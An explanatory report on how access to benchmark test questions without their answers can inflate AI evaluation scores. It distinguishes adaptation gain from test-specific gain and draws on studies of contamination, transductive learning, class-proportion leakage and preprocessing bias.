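# How Much Seeing Test Questions Without Answers Raises Benchmark Scores

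## What counts as exposure, and what counts as inflation

A benchmark is a fixed set of questions with known correct answers that researchers use to compare AI models. A model's score is the share of questions it answers correctly. A high score means little if the model trained on the answers, so many evaluators release the questions but keep the answers private. A developer with only the questions can still train a model on their text, have it practise on its own guesses, gather training material similar to the questions, or work out the answers. Any of these may raise the score.

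In this report, an *exposed question* is a test question whose text the developer has, with or without its answer. A *withheld answer* is the correct answer to a test question that the evaluator keeps private and uses only for scoring.

### How questions and answers come apart

Wang, Pruksachatkun and colleagues (2019) released *SuperGLUE*, a set of eight language tasks, in the usual way, with answers to the training questions but not to the test questions. Participants run their systems on the test questions and submit the predictions for scoring, at most twice a day and six times a month, because unlimited scoring would let them tune a system to the hidden answers. The older GLUE benchmark works in much the same way. In one of its test items, the system has to judge whether a news sentence about hostages in a Brazilian prison implies a shorter sentence about the same event. The public file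 has −1 in place of the answer. A user of the data-hosting site Hugging Face took this for a mistake and opened a thread, *Incorrect test set labels for RTE and CoLA datasets via load_dataset*. The reply was that the test labels are not public and that people submit their predictions to get a score.

Some evaluators withhold the questions too. *AusClinBench* (2026), a test of Australian clinical policy, has 30 public items and 112 private ones, on the grounds that whatever a benchmark publishes ends up in the next generation of training data.

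Developers can get test questions in several ways. The evaluator may publish the questions, or may have built them from text already on the web. An evaluator who tests a closed model through the developer's service sends every question to the developer's computers. Users also supply questions. Dubey (2024), in *Evaluating the fairness of task-adaptive pretraining on unlabeled test data*, notes that Gemma 2's developers deliberately trained it on prompts from the LMSYS benchmark. A contract can also give a developer access, as with FrontierMath, a benchmark of very hard mathematics problems.

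Contamination is the presence of test material in training data. In *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora*, Dodge, Sap and colleagues (2021) distinguished contamination that includes both inputs and labels from *input-only* contamination. They searched C4, a corpus of 156 billion tokens of web text, for the test inputs of the GLUE benchmark. The lowest and highest match rates both came from QNLI, a task in which a system decides whether a sentence from Wikipedia answers a question. C4 contained 53.6% of the sentences but only 1.8% of the questions. Exposure can therefore be partial, since a model trained on C4 would have seen many of the test sentences without the questions paired with them.

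The two kinds of contamination often occur together. In *Benchleaking Is Accelerating*, Qin, Xie and colleagues (2026) let four public base models (models that have had only their first, general training) continue generating text after answering a test question, and counted the other test items they reproduced word for word. ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base reproduced 89.0% of the questions in OpenBookQA, a set of elementary science questions, and for 85.4% of the set it also reproduced the answer options and the correct answer. MiMo-V2.5-Base reproduced 4.7% of the questions in PIQA, a test of physical common sense, and none of them with an answer. ERNIE's score on OpenBookQA could come from recalled answers, so it doesn't show how much seeing questions without answers raises scores.

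### What a score is supposed to predict

A benchmark is useful for estimating how well a model would do on questions outside it, since the evaluator already has the answers to the questions in it. Moscovich and Rosset (2019), in *On the cross-validation bias due to unsupervised preprocessing*, give the standard formal version. Suppose question–answer pairs (*x*, *y*) are drawn independently from some distribution *D*. The generalization error of a model *f* is its expected loss on a new pair from *D*. If each answer is scored as right or wrong, the model's expected accuracy on a new question is one minus that error. If nothing about the test pairs influenced *f*, its average error on the test is an unbiased estimate of the generalization error. The estimate from any one test may be too high or too low by chance, but these errors average out over many possible tests. Once the test questions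 have influenced *f*, the estimate is no longer guaranteed to be unbiased, even if the test answers were never used.

Readers usually want more than this. Raji and colleagues (2021) point out in *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark* that the designers of GLUE and SuperGLUE presented them as evaluations of general-purpose language understanding. A score may therefore have to predict either performance on new questions of the same kind or a much wider ability. A developer who uses the test questions can make the second prediction less accurate while hardly affecting the first.

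Scores also differ in how they treat repeated attempts, because a language model can give a different answer each time it runs. *Pass@1* is the model's chance of answering a question correctly in a single attempt, averaged over all questions. Evaluators often estimate it from several tries; Qin and colleagues used four per task on one coding benchmark and two on another. *Maj@n* is the share of questions for which the most frequent of *n* sampled answers is correct. A gain in one measure need not be a gain in the other, because maj@n also depends on how often the wrong answers agree. For example, a question that a model gets right in three of eight attempts contributes 37.5% to pass@1. The same question counts in full towards maj@8 if the five wrong answers all differ, but adds nothing if they are all the same.

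### Learning with the test in view

In the 1990s, Vladimir Vapnik, a founder of statistical learning theory, introduced a distinction into machine learning that applies directly to exposed questions. In *inductive learning*, the learner studies examples, forms a general rule, and applies the rule to inputs it has not seen before. In *transductive learning*, the learner has the test inputs while it works out its predictions for them, and it doesn't have to make predictions for any others. Vapnik preferred transduction where it was available, because finding a rule for every possible input is harder than labeling the inputs at hand, and he saw no reason to solve the harder problem in order to solve the easier one.

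Unlabeled inputs can help a learner because the way they group together can suggest where the boundary between classes lies. Suppose an office has ten labeled emails and a thousand unlabeled ones to sort into two folders. The ten labeled emails alone might allow a boundary almost anywhere, but if the thousand form two clear clusters, the learner can place the boundary in the gap between them. Another thousand emails from the same office would probably show the same gap. A learner that used those instead might do just as well, and it would still be inductive because it would not have trained on the emails it has to sort.

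### Three scores for one model

That observation suggests a way to measure what the exposed questions contribute. Score the same starting model three times on the same test, changing only the unlabeled text that it studies first:

| Unlabeled examples the model studies before the test | Score |
|---|---|
| None | *B* |
| Fresh examples of the same kind, none of them in the test | *F* |
| The test questions themselves | *T* |

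The *adaptation gain*, *F* − *B*, is the rise in score from using unlabeled questions of the same kind as the test questions but not in the test. The *test-specific gain*, *T* − *F*, is the further rise from using the test questions themselves instead. The *total gain*, *T* − *B*, is the sum of the two and measures the rise over a model that used no questions of that kind.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that *B* is 60.0%, *F* is 64.0% and *T* is 64.2%. The adaptation gain is then 4.0 percentage points, the test-specific gain is 0.2 and the total gain is 4.2. About 95% of the total gain would have happened even if the developer had never seen the test, provided the developer could find similar questions.

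Dubey ran this comparison on 25 text classification tasks. Each task used three separate samples: 50 to 500 unlabeled texts as the fresh set, 50 or 100 labeled texts for training, and a test set the same size as the fresh set. One copy of a language model (BERT or GPT-2, both small by present standards) first trained to predict words in the fresh texts, a second copy did the same with the test texts, and a third skipped this step. All three then trained on the same labeled texts and took the same test. Dubey found a consistent adaptation gain (fresh texts compared with skipping the step) and no detectable test-specific gain (test texts compared with fresh texts).

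The design depends on equal sample sizes. If the fresh set had been half as large as the test set, *F* would probably have been lower, and part of *T* − *F* would have reflected the difference in the amount of text. *T* − *F* is also small compared with ordinary noise. On a test of 500 questions, 0.2 points is one question, while the standard error of a 64% score is about 2 points. Scoring every copy on the same questions removes only some of that noise, so Dubey redrew the samples 20 times per task at the largest size and 100 times at the two smallest.

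### How much inflation?

A score is inflated when it rises without a matching rise in what it is supposed to predict. In the invented example, the developer reports 64.2%, and how inflated that score is depends on what a reader uses it to predict.

For a reader who wants to know how the model will do on new questions of the same kind, the inflation is 0.2 points. The model that adapted to the test questions would score about 64.0% on new ones, because the text it adapted to is just other text of the same kind as the new questions. Its test score is therefore too high by the test-specific gain. Moscovich and Rosset define the bias from using test inputs in essentially this way, as the expected gap between error on the test and error on new samples. Because they count errors and a benchmark counts correct answers, the sign is reversed, and a negative bias in their sense makes a model look better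 than it is.

Adaptation can mislead a reader who is choosing between two models. Suppose model A scores 62.0% without adaptation, and model B, which would have scored 60.0%, scores 64.2% after adapting to the test questions. B now leads by 2.2 points instead of trailing by 2.0. B would also win on new questions of the same kind, by 64.0% to 62.0%, but A may still be better at other work. Dubey qualifies the null result by noting that if adaptation improves B only within the benchmark's distribution, B's lead is no sign of an advantage on real tasks, and that it therefore still matters whether a model trained on the test's text. The adaptation gain would mislead the reader here even if the test-specific gain were exactly zero. Giving A the same adaptation would make the comparison fair, but it would not make either score a better measure of general ability.

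A harsher baseline gives much larger figures. Qin and colleagues recompute each model's score with every reproduced test item marked wrong, which lowers ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base's average over 20 benchmarks from 85.2% to 68.6%. Its score on HumanEval, a set of short programming problems, falls from 100% to 3.7%. The model would surely solve more than 3.7% of those problems if it had never seen them, so the 16.6-point drop in the average is better read as an upper limit on what the detected items contributed than as an estimate of inflation.

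Evaluators sometimes compare scores on exposed questions with scores on questions that the developer never had. If the unexposed questions came from the same process as the exposed ones (*matched control questions*), the difference estimates the test-specific gain. In the invented example, the difference would be 0.2 points, and the comparison would miss the 4.0 points of adaptation because they raise both scores equally. If the sets differ in difficulty, the difference may have the wrong sign. On *AusClinBench*, the 28 models scored on average 3.8 points lower on the public items than on the private ones. This shows that the public items are no easier for the models, but it doesn't rule out that exposure raised scores on them.

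### Whether using test inputs is fair

*The Elements of Statistical Learning*, by Hastie, Tibshirani and Friedman, is the standard source for the argument that analysts may use test data without its labels. The book says to choose predictors without the test samples, with one exception for screening that ignores the labels. For example, an analyst may keep the 1,000 predictors with the highest variance across all the samples, since this filter gives no "unfair advantage". Screening that uses the labels can make the measured error far too low. One of the book's simulations has 50 samples and 5,000 predictors unrelated to the class labels, so no classifier can do better than a 50% error rate. An analyst who picks the 100 predictors that correlate best with the labels across all 50 samples, before setting samples aside for testing, measures an average error of 3%.

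Moscovich and Rosset tested that example. They simulated data, kept the predictors with the highest variance across the combined training and validation samples, fitted a linear regression, and compared its error on the validation samples with its error on new ones. Averaged over 100,000 runs, the validation error was surprisingly higher, which made the model look worse than it was. The exception therefore does not hold as a general rule. Some predictors were selected because they happened to take extreme values in the validation samples, and those extreme values produced larger errors. In another of their examples, the bias changes sign as the noise in the data grows. They also found that seven of 20 *Science* papers that used cross-validated prediction had first processed the full data set in some such way.

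Opponents of using test inputs more often state a rule or make a passing remark than give an argument. Gururangan, Marasović and colleagues (2020), in *Don't Stop Pretraining*, recommend further training on a task's unlabeled text, but they take that text from the training set. In an appendix on the best earlier results, they set aside a score of 97.42% on IMDB, a collection of film reviews, and their only stated objection is that the researchers who reported it "train their word vectors on the test set" (word vectors are numerical representations of words learned from text). The rules of SuperGLUE forbid participants to use the unlabeled test data in developing a system "in any way". They also forbid systems that share information across test examples, which amounts to a ban on transduction. *AttuneBench* (2026), a test of emotional intelligence in conversation, bars training on its conversations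 as well as on the human judgments about them, though no technical measure enforces the rule. The designers of RAFT, a text classification benchmark, instead encouraged participants to train on its unlabeled test texts.

Dodge and colleagues take a position in between. They consider unlabeled text from a task's training set generally harmless for classification, but warn that it could make results misleading when a test is meant to measure what a model can do with few or no labeled examples.

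Part of this disagreement comes from judging different things. Hastie, Tibshirani and Friedman were writing about bias in an estimate of error, where only the test-specific gain counts. Gururangan and colleagues were comparing systems in a table of results, where a rival's total gain counts. Experiments can measure the bias for a given method and kind of data. So far they have found a real bias for some statistical procedures, but none that Dubey could detect for language models on text classification. Whether the total gain should count depends on how people will use the model. A team that has to label a fixed archive of ten thousand reviews has all of them before it labels any, so a transductive score, including the test-specific gain, is a fair forecast of its results. A public chatbot answers questions that its developer has never seen, many of them unlike anything in the benchmark, so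 the developer cannot claim the 0.2 points, or possibly most of the other 4.0.

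## How a set of questions gives away information about its answers

Unlabeled emails help a learner sort other emails only if the way they group is related to the folders they belong in. Suppose an office files each email by whether it has an even or an odd number of characters. The emails might still form two clear clusters, perhaps invoices and meeting requests, but the clusters would not help the learner choose the right folder.

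Probability notation makes the condition exact. Let *p*(*x*, *y*) be the probability of drawing question *x* together with answer *y*. It splits into two factors:

*p*(*x*, *y*) = *p*(*x*) × *p*(*y* | *x*)

A model's score depends on how well it captures *p*(*y* | *x*), the probability of answer *y* given question *x*, whereas questions without answers are a sample only from *p*(*x*), the distribution of questions. In *Semi-Supervised Learning*, an edited volume on learning from labeled and unlabeled examples together, Chapelle, Schölkopf and Zien (2006) state that knowledge of *p*(*x*) must help in inferring *p*(*y* | *x*). Otherwise, unlabeled examples cannot improve the predictions, and they can make them worse by leading the learner towards the wrong decision boundary.

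### Two clusters and two labels

The two factors, *p*(*x*) and *p*(*y* | *x*), are often linked because different answers go with different kinds of input. The joint probability also equals *p*(*y*) × *p*(*x* | *y*), so *p*(*x*) is a mixture of distributions, one for each answer. A learner that can separate these distributions only needs to find out which answer goes with each. In practice, this idea usually takes the form of the *cluster assumption*, that points in the same cluster are likely to belong to the same class. Equivalently, the boundary between classes should run through a region with few points. In Chapelle and colleagues' example of handwritten digits, an input on the boundary between 0 and 1 would probably look like a very elongated zero, which people rarely write.

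An invented example shows how large the effect can be. Suppose a learner sorts emails into two equally common folders, using a single number for each email. The numbers are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, around 0 in folder A and around 4 in folder B. The best boundary is at 2, where the learner missorts 2.3% of emails. The learner has one labeled email from each folder, and by chance their numbers are 1 and 5, so it puts the boundary halfway between them, at 3. It then missorts 16% of folder B and almost none of folder A, or about 8.0% of all emails. If the learner also gets a large set of unlabeled emails, it can find where emails are sparsest between the two groups, which is at 2. It moves the boundary there and uses the two labels only to tell which side belongs to which folder. Accuracy rises from 92.0% to 97.7%. All 5.7 points are adaptation gain, because the unlabeled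 set need not contain any email from the test.

Naming the sides takes very few labels. A single labeled email has a 2.3% chance of lying on the wrong side of the boundary, which would give the sides the wrong names. With three labeled emails and a majority vote, the chance of wrong names is 0.15%, and with five it is about 0.01%. Chapelle and colleagues report that Castelli and Cover proved a general version of this in 1995. If the learner has unlimited unlabeled points, and the blend splits into classes in only one way, the error falls exponentially towards its lowest possible value as labeled points are added.

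Some labels are still necessary. In *The relative value of labeled and unlabeled samples in pattern recognition* (1996), Castelli and Cover considered a learner that already has both distributions but doesn't know which class has which, or how common each class is. They showed that this learner needs labeled samples to build any classification rule, and that labeled samples are exponentially more valuable to it than unlabeled ones. Swapping the names of the two classes leaves *p*(*x*) unchanged, so the learner can't work out which name belongs to which class from any number of unlabeled points. A developer who has only a benchmark's questions has the same problem and must get the names from elsewhere, such as a few training examples or a model that already answers many of the questions correctly.

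### No gain without assumptions

In the email example, the learner benefited because the clusters matched the folders. *Does Unlabeled Data Provably Help?* (Ben-David, Lu and Pál, 2008) examines how much unlabeled inputs can help a learner that cannot assume such a match. It compares an ordinary learner with one that knows *p*(*x*) perfectly, as if it had seen infinitely many unlabeled inputs, by how many labeled examples each needs to come close, with high probability, to the best rule of a given type. For simple rules on a line, such as "everything above this threshold is positive", and for any smooth *p*(*x*), knowing *p*(*x*) reduces that number by at most a constant factor, such as two.

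The threshold case shows where a factor of two can come from. Suppose some threshold sorts every input correctly, and 4% of all inputs fall between the highest labeled negative example and the lowest labeled positive one. The threshold must lie in that gap. With no information about *p*(*x*), a learner has to pick a point in the gap blindly and may be wrong about nearly all of the 4%. A learner given *p*(*x*) can pick the point with 2% of inputs on either side, which limits its error to 2%. It cannot guarantee a lower error, because the positions of the inputs within the gap are no evidence of where the threshold is.

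Ben-David and colleagues also showed that the cluster assumption can mislead a learner even when the data seem to fit it. In one of their examples, each class follows a normal distribution, one centered on 0 and the other, more spread out, centered on 4. The point between the centers with the fewest inputs is not the best boundary, because the wider class extends into the range of the narrower one. The error rates of the two classes add up to about 0.17 at the best boundary and 0.21 at the emptiest point, so a learner that puts its boundary at the emptiest point makes roughly a quarter more mistakes. If both distributions have a standard deviation of 1 and their centers are only 2 apart, there is no gap, and the best boundary runs through the densest part of the data.

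They conjectured that the constant-factor limit applies to every type of rule, but Darnstädt, Simon and Szörényi (2013) later proved in *Unlabeled Data Does Provably Help* that the saving in labels can be arbitrarily large when the set of possible rules is rich enough. *The Information-Theoretic Value of Unlabeled Data in Semi-Supervised Learning* gives an example in which each input consists of *n* yes-or-no features. Knowing *p*(*x*) reduces the number of labels needed by a factor that grows like log *n* if the answer is a copy of one feature, but saves nothing if the answer can be any function of the input.

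These worst-case results show that large gains can't be guaranteed for every possible way of assigning answers. They don't rule out large gains on real emails or exam questions, where answers are far from arbitrary. Under a strong form of the cluster assumption, Ben-David and colleagues' own limit allows a saving of up to a factor of *d*, the number of dimensions of the input. That limit is tight for points on a line but very loose for documents, which can have thousands of dimensions, one for each word.

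### Whether the question or the answer came first

*On Causal and Anticausal Learning* (Schölkopf et al., 2012) proposed a rule of thumb for when to expect the link between *p*(*x*) and *p*(*y* | *x*). The rule depends on whether the learner predicts an effect from its cause (*causal* learning, where the input produces the answer) or a cause from its effect (*anticausal* learning, where the answer produces the input). *Causal Machine Learning* (2022), a survey, applies the distinction to data collection. If annotators label existing texts, the text comes before the label, so the task is causal. In sentiment classification of film reviews, the reviewer's opinion comes before the text and shapes it, so the task is anticausal.

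The argument relies on the principle that a cause and the mechanism that turns it into an effect are independent, so knowing one gives no information about the other. *Semi-Supervised Learning, Causality and the Conditional Cluster Assumption* (2019) applies this principle to unlabeled inputs. When *x* causes *y*, *p*(*x*) describes the cause and *p*(*y* | *x*) describes the mechanism, so unlabeled inputs should be useless. When *y* causes *x*, *p*(*y*) describes the cause and *p*(*x* | *y*) describes the mechanism. Together they determine *p*(*x*), which may therefore contain information about the mechanism, so unlabeled inputs can help. The two email folders are an example of this second case if people first decide to send an invoice and then write one.

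*From Statistical to Causal Learning* (2022) cites a meta-analysis of published comparisons in which learning from unlabeled inputs tended to work where the principle predicted it would. Jin and colleagues reached a similar conclusion for language tasks in *Causal Direction of Data Collection Matters* (2021). They found that a simple description of how people collected a data set was surprisingly effective for judging whether unlabeled text would help, and they recommended that researchers record the causal direction whenever they collect new data.

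Benchmarks contain both sorts of question. A mathematician may pose a problem and then work out the solution, while a quiz writer may pick "Brasília" and then compose a clue for it. By this argument, a set of problems like the mathematician's should reveal little about how to solve any of them. But the principle is an assumption about how the world works, and many data sets mix the two directions. Dubey considered whether the test-specific gain might appear only in anticausal tasks and not in causal ones, but the average gain or loss was under one point in each of the 25 tasks.

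### Clusters in the test: the transductive support vector machine

Some of the earliest large experiments with exposed test inputs used an algorithm that applies the cluster assumption directly to the test. An ordinary *support vector machine* looks for the boundary that separates the labeled examples with the widest possible margin, meaning the distance from the boundary to the nearest example. The transductive version also counts the test inputs when it measures the margin. Since it doesn't have their labels, it has to choose the labels and the boundary together. Write *w* and *b* for the direction and position of the boundary, and +1 and −1 for the classes. The algorithm then solves:

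minimize ½‖*w*‖², subject to

*y*ᵢ(*w* · *x*ᵢ + *b*) ≥ 1 for every labeled example *i*, and

*y*ⱼ\*(*w* · *x*ⱼ\* + *b*) ≥ 1 for every test input *j*, with each guessed label *y*ⱼ\* either +1 or −1.

The margin is 1/‖*w*‖, so a small ‖*w*‖ gives a wide margin. A boundary with a wide margin cannot cut through a cluster, because it would pass too close to some of the points.

Vapnik's theory explains why a wide margin is valuable. A test of *k* inputs has 2ᵏ possible labelings, and a learner with so many to choose from can easily find a wrong one that fits its few labeled examples. Requiring a wide margin rules out most of these labelings. If *N* points lie in a ball of diameter *R*, at most (*eN*/*d*)ᵈ labelings have a margin of at least *ρ*, where *d* = *R*²/*ρ*² + 1. For 100 points and a margin one third of the diameter, that bound is about 2 × 10¹⁴, compared with about 10³⁰ labelings when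 the margin is unrestricted. Requiring a wide margin does harm if it rules out the correct labeling, which may happen.

Thorsten Joachims, who developed a practical version of the algorithm, argued that it suits documents because words occur in groups. In his chapter of the book by Chapelle and colleagues, he notes that a Google search for "pepper" and "salt" returned 3.5 million pages, while "pepper" and "physics" returned 248,000, although "physics" was more common on the web than "salt". His toy example has three documents about nuclear physics and three about cooking, with one of each labeled. One unlabeled physics document shares no informative word with the labeled one, but the third physics document shares words with both. Straight boundaries can produce all 16 labelings of the four unlabeled documents, and the labeling with the widest margin is the one a human reader would choose.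 An ordinary support vector machine has no way to find that labeling because it does not use information about which words occur together in the test documents.

*Transductive Inference for Text Classification using Support Vector Machines* (Joachims, 1999) tested the method on three collections. The main one was Reuters-21578, a set of 1987 news stories with 9,603 training documents and 3,299 test documents. For each of the ten most frequent topics, a classifier had to pick out the stories on that topic. Joachims varied the number of labeled documents from 17 to 9,603. The transductive version's advantage over the ordinary one was largest with the fewest labels and almost disappeared with thousands, since labeled documents also show which words go together. He then kept the number of labeled documents at 17 and varied the number of unlabeled test documents available to the algorithm from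 206 to 3,299. The advantage grew with the number of test documents but had begun to level off by 3,299.

Joachims's chapter reviews mixed results from other researchers. On newsgroup articles with 16 labeled examples, the transductive version nearly halved the error. On a standard collection of small, mostly non-text data sets the differences were minor, and in predicting the functions of proteins it did significantly worse than the ordinary version. Part of the trouble may be computational. Nobody has an efficient way to find the best labeling of a large test set, so practical programs use approximate methods that may miss it.

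None of these comparisons isolates the test-specific gain. The ordinary support vector machine had no unlabeled documents, so the experiments measured the total gain, and 3,299 other Reuters stories might have helped just as much. Chapelle and colleagues make the same point about transductive methods in general. A transductive method might beat an inductive one because its problem is easier, as Vapnik held, or simply because it had more data. They found ample evidence that more data helps, but knew of no experiment that separately supported Vapnik's explanation.

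### Known proportions of answers

Joachims's program also needs to know the share of test documents that belong to the topic. Without it, the algorithm tends to put every test document in the same class, because that usually gives the widest margin. The user either supplies the share or lets the program estimate it from the training set, and the program then keeps it fixed. The share is a fact about the withheld answers, and knowing it can help a lot.

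Suppose a test has 100 yes-or-no questions, and the developer knows that exactly 50 of the correct answers are "yes". A model answers "yes" 60 times. It gets 45 of the 50 "yes" questions and 35 of the 50 "no" questions right, for a score of 80%. At least ten of its "yes" answers must be wrong, so the developer changes the ten in which the model had the least confidence. If eight of those ten were wrong, the score rises to 86%, although the model has learned nothing about any single question.

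Veilleux, Boudiaf and colleagues (2022), in *Realistic Evaluation of Transductive Few-Shot Learning*, measured how much image classifiers had been gaining from the make-up of their tests. In a few-shot test, a model sees a few labeled pictures from classes that are new to it, often one or five pictures for each of five classes, and then classifies 75 unlabeled pictures. Researchers had always built these tests with exactly 15 unlabeled pictures per class. Doing so requires knowing the answers, so the test gives away information that an ordinary set of pictures would not.

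Several leading transductive methods had this balance built in. PT-MAP, then the best performer on several benchmarks, requires each of the five classes to receive exactly one fifth of the 75 pictures. TIM encourages balance without requiring it, by rewarding predictions whose average over the test, *p̂*, has high entropy. For *K* classes, that entropy equals log *K* minus the Kullback–Leibler divergence of *p̂* from an even split, so the reward is greatest when the predicted classes are equally common.

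Veilleux and colleagues kept the 75 pictures but drew the class proportions at random for each task. With their settings, a class still had 15 pictures on average, with a standard deviation of about nine. The table shows percent accuracy on *mini*-ImageNet, a standard set of small photographs, averaged over 10,000 tasks. SimpleShot, an inductive method, classifies one picture at a time, so the proportions barely affect its accuracy.

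| Method | One label per class: balanced test | One label per class: random proportions | Five labels per class: balanced test | Five labels per class: random proportions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleShot (inductive) | 63.0 | 63.0 | 80.1 | 80.1 |
| PT-MAP | 76.9 | 60.1 | 85.3 | 67.1 |
| TIM | 71.8 | 67.3 | 83.9 | 79.8 |
| LaplacianShot | 70.1 | 65.4 | 82.1 | 81.6 |
| BD-CSPN | 69.4 | 67.0 | 82.0 | 80.2 |

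With one label per class, PT-MAP goes from 13.9 points ahead of SimpleShot to 2.9 points behind it. Across all the data sets and networks in the study, PT-MAP loses about 17 to 20 points. TIM loses little in the table only because Veilleux and colleagues had already reduced the weight on its balancing term; the original version lost up to 20 points.

Even without the balance, the other transductive methods kept an advantage of 2.4 to 4.3 points with one label per class, because they could still use the way the pictures cluster. With five labels per class, the advantage shrank to between −0.3 and 1.5 points. Veilleux and colleagues also built a version of TIM that tolerates uneven classes. On the random proportions, it scored 67.4% with one label per class and 82.5% with five, which is 4.4 and 2.4 points above SimpleShot. Much of the apparent benefit of seeing the test pictures had therefore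 come from the evaluators' choice to include 15 pictures of each class, which people classifying their own photographs would have no reason to expect.

### Questions that belong together

Test questions can also constrain each other's answers in small groups. QNLI, the question-and-sentence task in GLUE, pairs questions about Wikipedia paragraphs with sentences from the same paragraph, usually only one of which contains the answer. The official task is to judge each pair separately, but anyone with the test file can group the pairs that share a question, score every candidate sentence, and mark only the highest-scoring one as the answer. Several teams on the GLUE leaderboard in 2019 turned the task into a ranking problem in this way, including the XLNet and RoBERTa teams.

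Ranking candidates is easier than judging each one separately because it cancels out whatever they have in common. Suppose a model scores the correct and incorrect sentences 0.9 and 0.6 for a plainly worded question, and 0.4 and 0.2 for an obscurely worded one. If it judges each sentence against a threshold of 0.5, it wrongly accepts the 0.6 and wrongly rejects the 0.4, so it gets two out of four right. If it picks the higher score in each pair, it gets all four right.

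The gain can be large even when the questions don't differ in this way. Suppose a model's scores for correct and incorrect sentences follow normal distributions with a standard deviation of 1 and means 3 apart. A threshold halfway between the means classifies 93.3% of sentences correctly. If every question has one correct and one incorrect candidate, choosing the one with the higher score is right 98.3% of the time, using the same scores.

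Those 5.0 points are purely test-specific gain. A thousand new questions with their own candidate sentences would add nothing to it, because only the other pair about the same question helps with a given pair. Whether the gain is inflation again depends on the use. A search engine that has to find the answer within a paragraph always has all the candidates, so ranking them is natural. But the QNLI score was meant to measure whether a model can tell if a given sentence answers a given question, and the ranked score is too high for that purpose. The SuperGLUE rule against sharing information across test examples excludes this kind of ranking.

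### Preprocessing that includes the test inputs

Test inputs can affect a score even when nobody tries to exploit them, because analysts routinely rescale, filter or regroup a whole data set before setting part of it aside for testing. Moscovich and Rosset examined a variance filter that made models look worse than they were, and another of their examples shows why the bias can be in either direction.

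In that example an analyst predicts a number from a category, such as the price of a house from its district. There are *C* equally common districts. Their true averages vary around 0 with a variance of 1, and individual prices vary around the district average with a variance of *σ*². The analyst has *n* houses for training and one for validation. Before splitting them, the analyst groups all districts that occur only once in the whole data set as "rare". The analyst then predicts 0 for rare districts and the average price of the district's training houses for any other district.

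The validation house gets special treatment in just one situation, when its district has exactly one training house. The validation house itself brings the count to two, so the district escapes the "rare" label and the analyst predicts from the single training house. A new house from a district with one training house would usually find that district among the rare ones, and the prediction would be 0. Predicting from a single house adds *σ*² to the expected squared error, while predicting 0 adds 1. The bias is the difference between these costs times the probability that the situation arises:

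bias = (*σ*² − 1) × (*n*/*C*) × (1 − 1/*C*)ⁿ

If prices within a district are nearly uniform, *σ*² is below 1, the bias is negative, and the analyst's method looks better than it is. If they vary widely, the single training house predicts poorly, and the validation error is too high. With 20 districts, 20 training houses and no variation within districts, the bias is −0.36, which is large compared with the error of 1 from predicting 0 for every house. With 100 training houses, the bias is −0.03, because almost no district then has only one training house.

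The bias from the variance filter also fades as the sample grows, provided that the number of predictors stays the same. If the sample size stays the same and the number of predictors *p* grows, the bias approaches *p*/*n* in a simplified version of the model and so has no upper limit. The model's total error also grows in proportion to *p*, however, so the bias remains at about 1/*n* of the total. The bias can still affect decisions. In one simulation with 100 predictors and 20 to 25 training samples, an analyst relying on the validation error would have discarded the fitted model and always predicted 0, although the fitted model was better on new data.

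There is little evidence from real data. Moscovich and Rosset found only one earlier study of the problem, by Hornung and colleagues (2015), which used measurements of gene activity. In that study, compressing the full data set by principal component analysis before the split made the results look too good, but a standard normalization procedure caused no substantial bias. For text, Dubey saw no sign of a bias that shrinks with sample size, since the test-specific gain was already close to zero with 50 texts.

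A larger sample does not always remove the bias. Moscovich and Rosset show this with a deliberately contrived procedure that leaves every input in the data set unchanged, including the validation inputs, and replaces any other input with 0. It does not use the validation answers. In a problem where the right answer equals the input, a model trained after this step makes no errors on the validation set. On new inputs it always predicts 0, which is no better than ignoring the input, however large the sample was. No analyst would adopt this procedure by accident, but a developer who prepared a model only for one list of exposed questions would be doing something similar.

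## Training on the question text alone

A developer who has only a benchmark's questions can still train a model on them as ordinary text. GPT-2 and most later language models learn by predicting the next token, a token being a word or part of a word. For a question with tokens *x*₁ to *x*ₙ, training changes the model's parameters to reduce

loss = −[log *p*(*x*₁) + log *p*(*x*₂ | *x*₁) + … + log *p*(*x*ₙ | *x*₁, …, *x*ₙ₋₁)]

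BERT instead learns to fill in hidden words using the words on both sides. Either way, the model learns to predict only words in the question.

Training on the question "In what year did the Clifton Suspension Bridge open?" might raise the model's probability of "Bridge" after "Clifton Suspension" from 80% to 99%. The training loss doesn't include the answer, 1864, so it doesn't push the model towards 1864 rather than 1854. The probability of 1864 may still rise or fall, because the model uses the same parameters to predict questions and answers.

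Training on the question text can help indirectly. A model trained on a test's airline tweets may represent slang and flight jargon better, which makes it easier to learn to tell complaints from praise from a few labeled tweets. Training on other airline tweets would help in the same way, so this benefit is adaptation gain. The gain is test-specific only if training on a particular tweet helps the model classify that tweet more than it helps with similar ones.

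### Text classification

Dubey's comparison on 25 classification tasks measured both gains. The table gives them in points, averaged over all tasks and samples.

| Labeled texts | Unlabeled texts | BERT: adaptation gain | BERT: test-specific gain | GPT-2: adaptation gain | GPT-2: test-specific gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 50 | 4.1 | +0.19 | 3.8 | +0.18 |
| 50 | 100 | 3.9 | +0.18 | 4.1 | +0.11 |
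| 50 | 200 | 3.9 | −0.39 | 4.4 | −0.05 |
| 50 | 500 | 3.5 | +0.48 | 4.6 | −0.08 |
| 100 | 50 | 6.2 | −0.08 | 2.2 | −0.05 |
| 100 | 100 | 6.1 | −0.37 | 2.5 | +0.03 |
| 100 | 200 | 4.1 | +0.33 | 6.3 | −0.01 |
| 100 | 500 | 6.1 | −0.16 | 3.9 | −0.21 |

The 16 adaptation gains average 4.4 points, and the 16 test-specific gains average 0.01. Adaptation raised the average score in 23 of the 25 tasks, so the training clearly had an effect, and the test-specific gains were not near zero merely because the training was too weak.

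An average near zero can also result from real gains in some tasks cancelling out losses in others. The test-specific gain was positive in 12 tasks and negative in 13. Dubey looked more closely at every task where the test texts gave an advantage of at least 3 points in some configuration. All of these cases came from BERT, whose results varied more from run to run, and the advantage showed no clear pattern across sample sizes.

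One pass over the test texts may have been too few for the models to memorize them, so Dubey trained GPT-2 on the unlabeled texts twice. Its final loss on them fell by 20% on average, but its classification accuracy dropped below that of a copy that had not been trained on any unlabeled texts, a sign of overfitting. Accuracy fell as much with the test texts as with fresh texts, so fitting the test questions more closely brought no advantage. Two passes is still much less exposure than a model can get to a popular benchmark that appears on hundreds of web pages.

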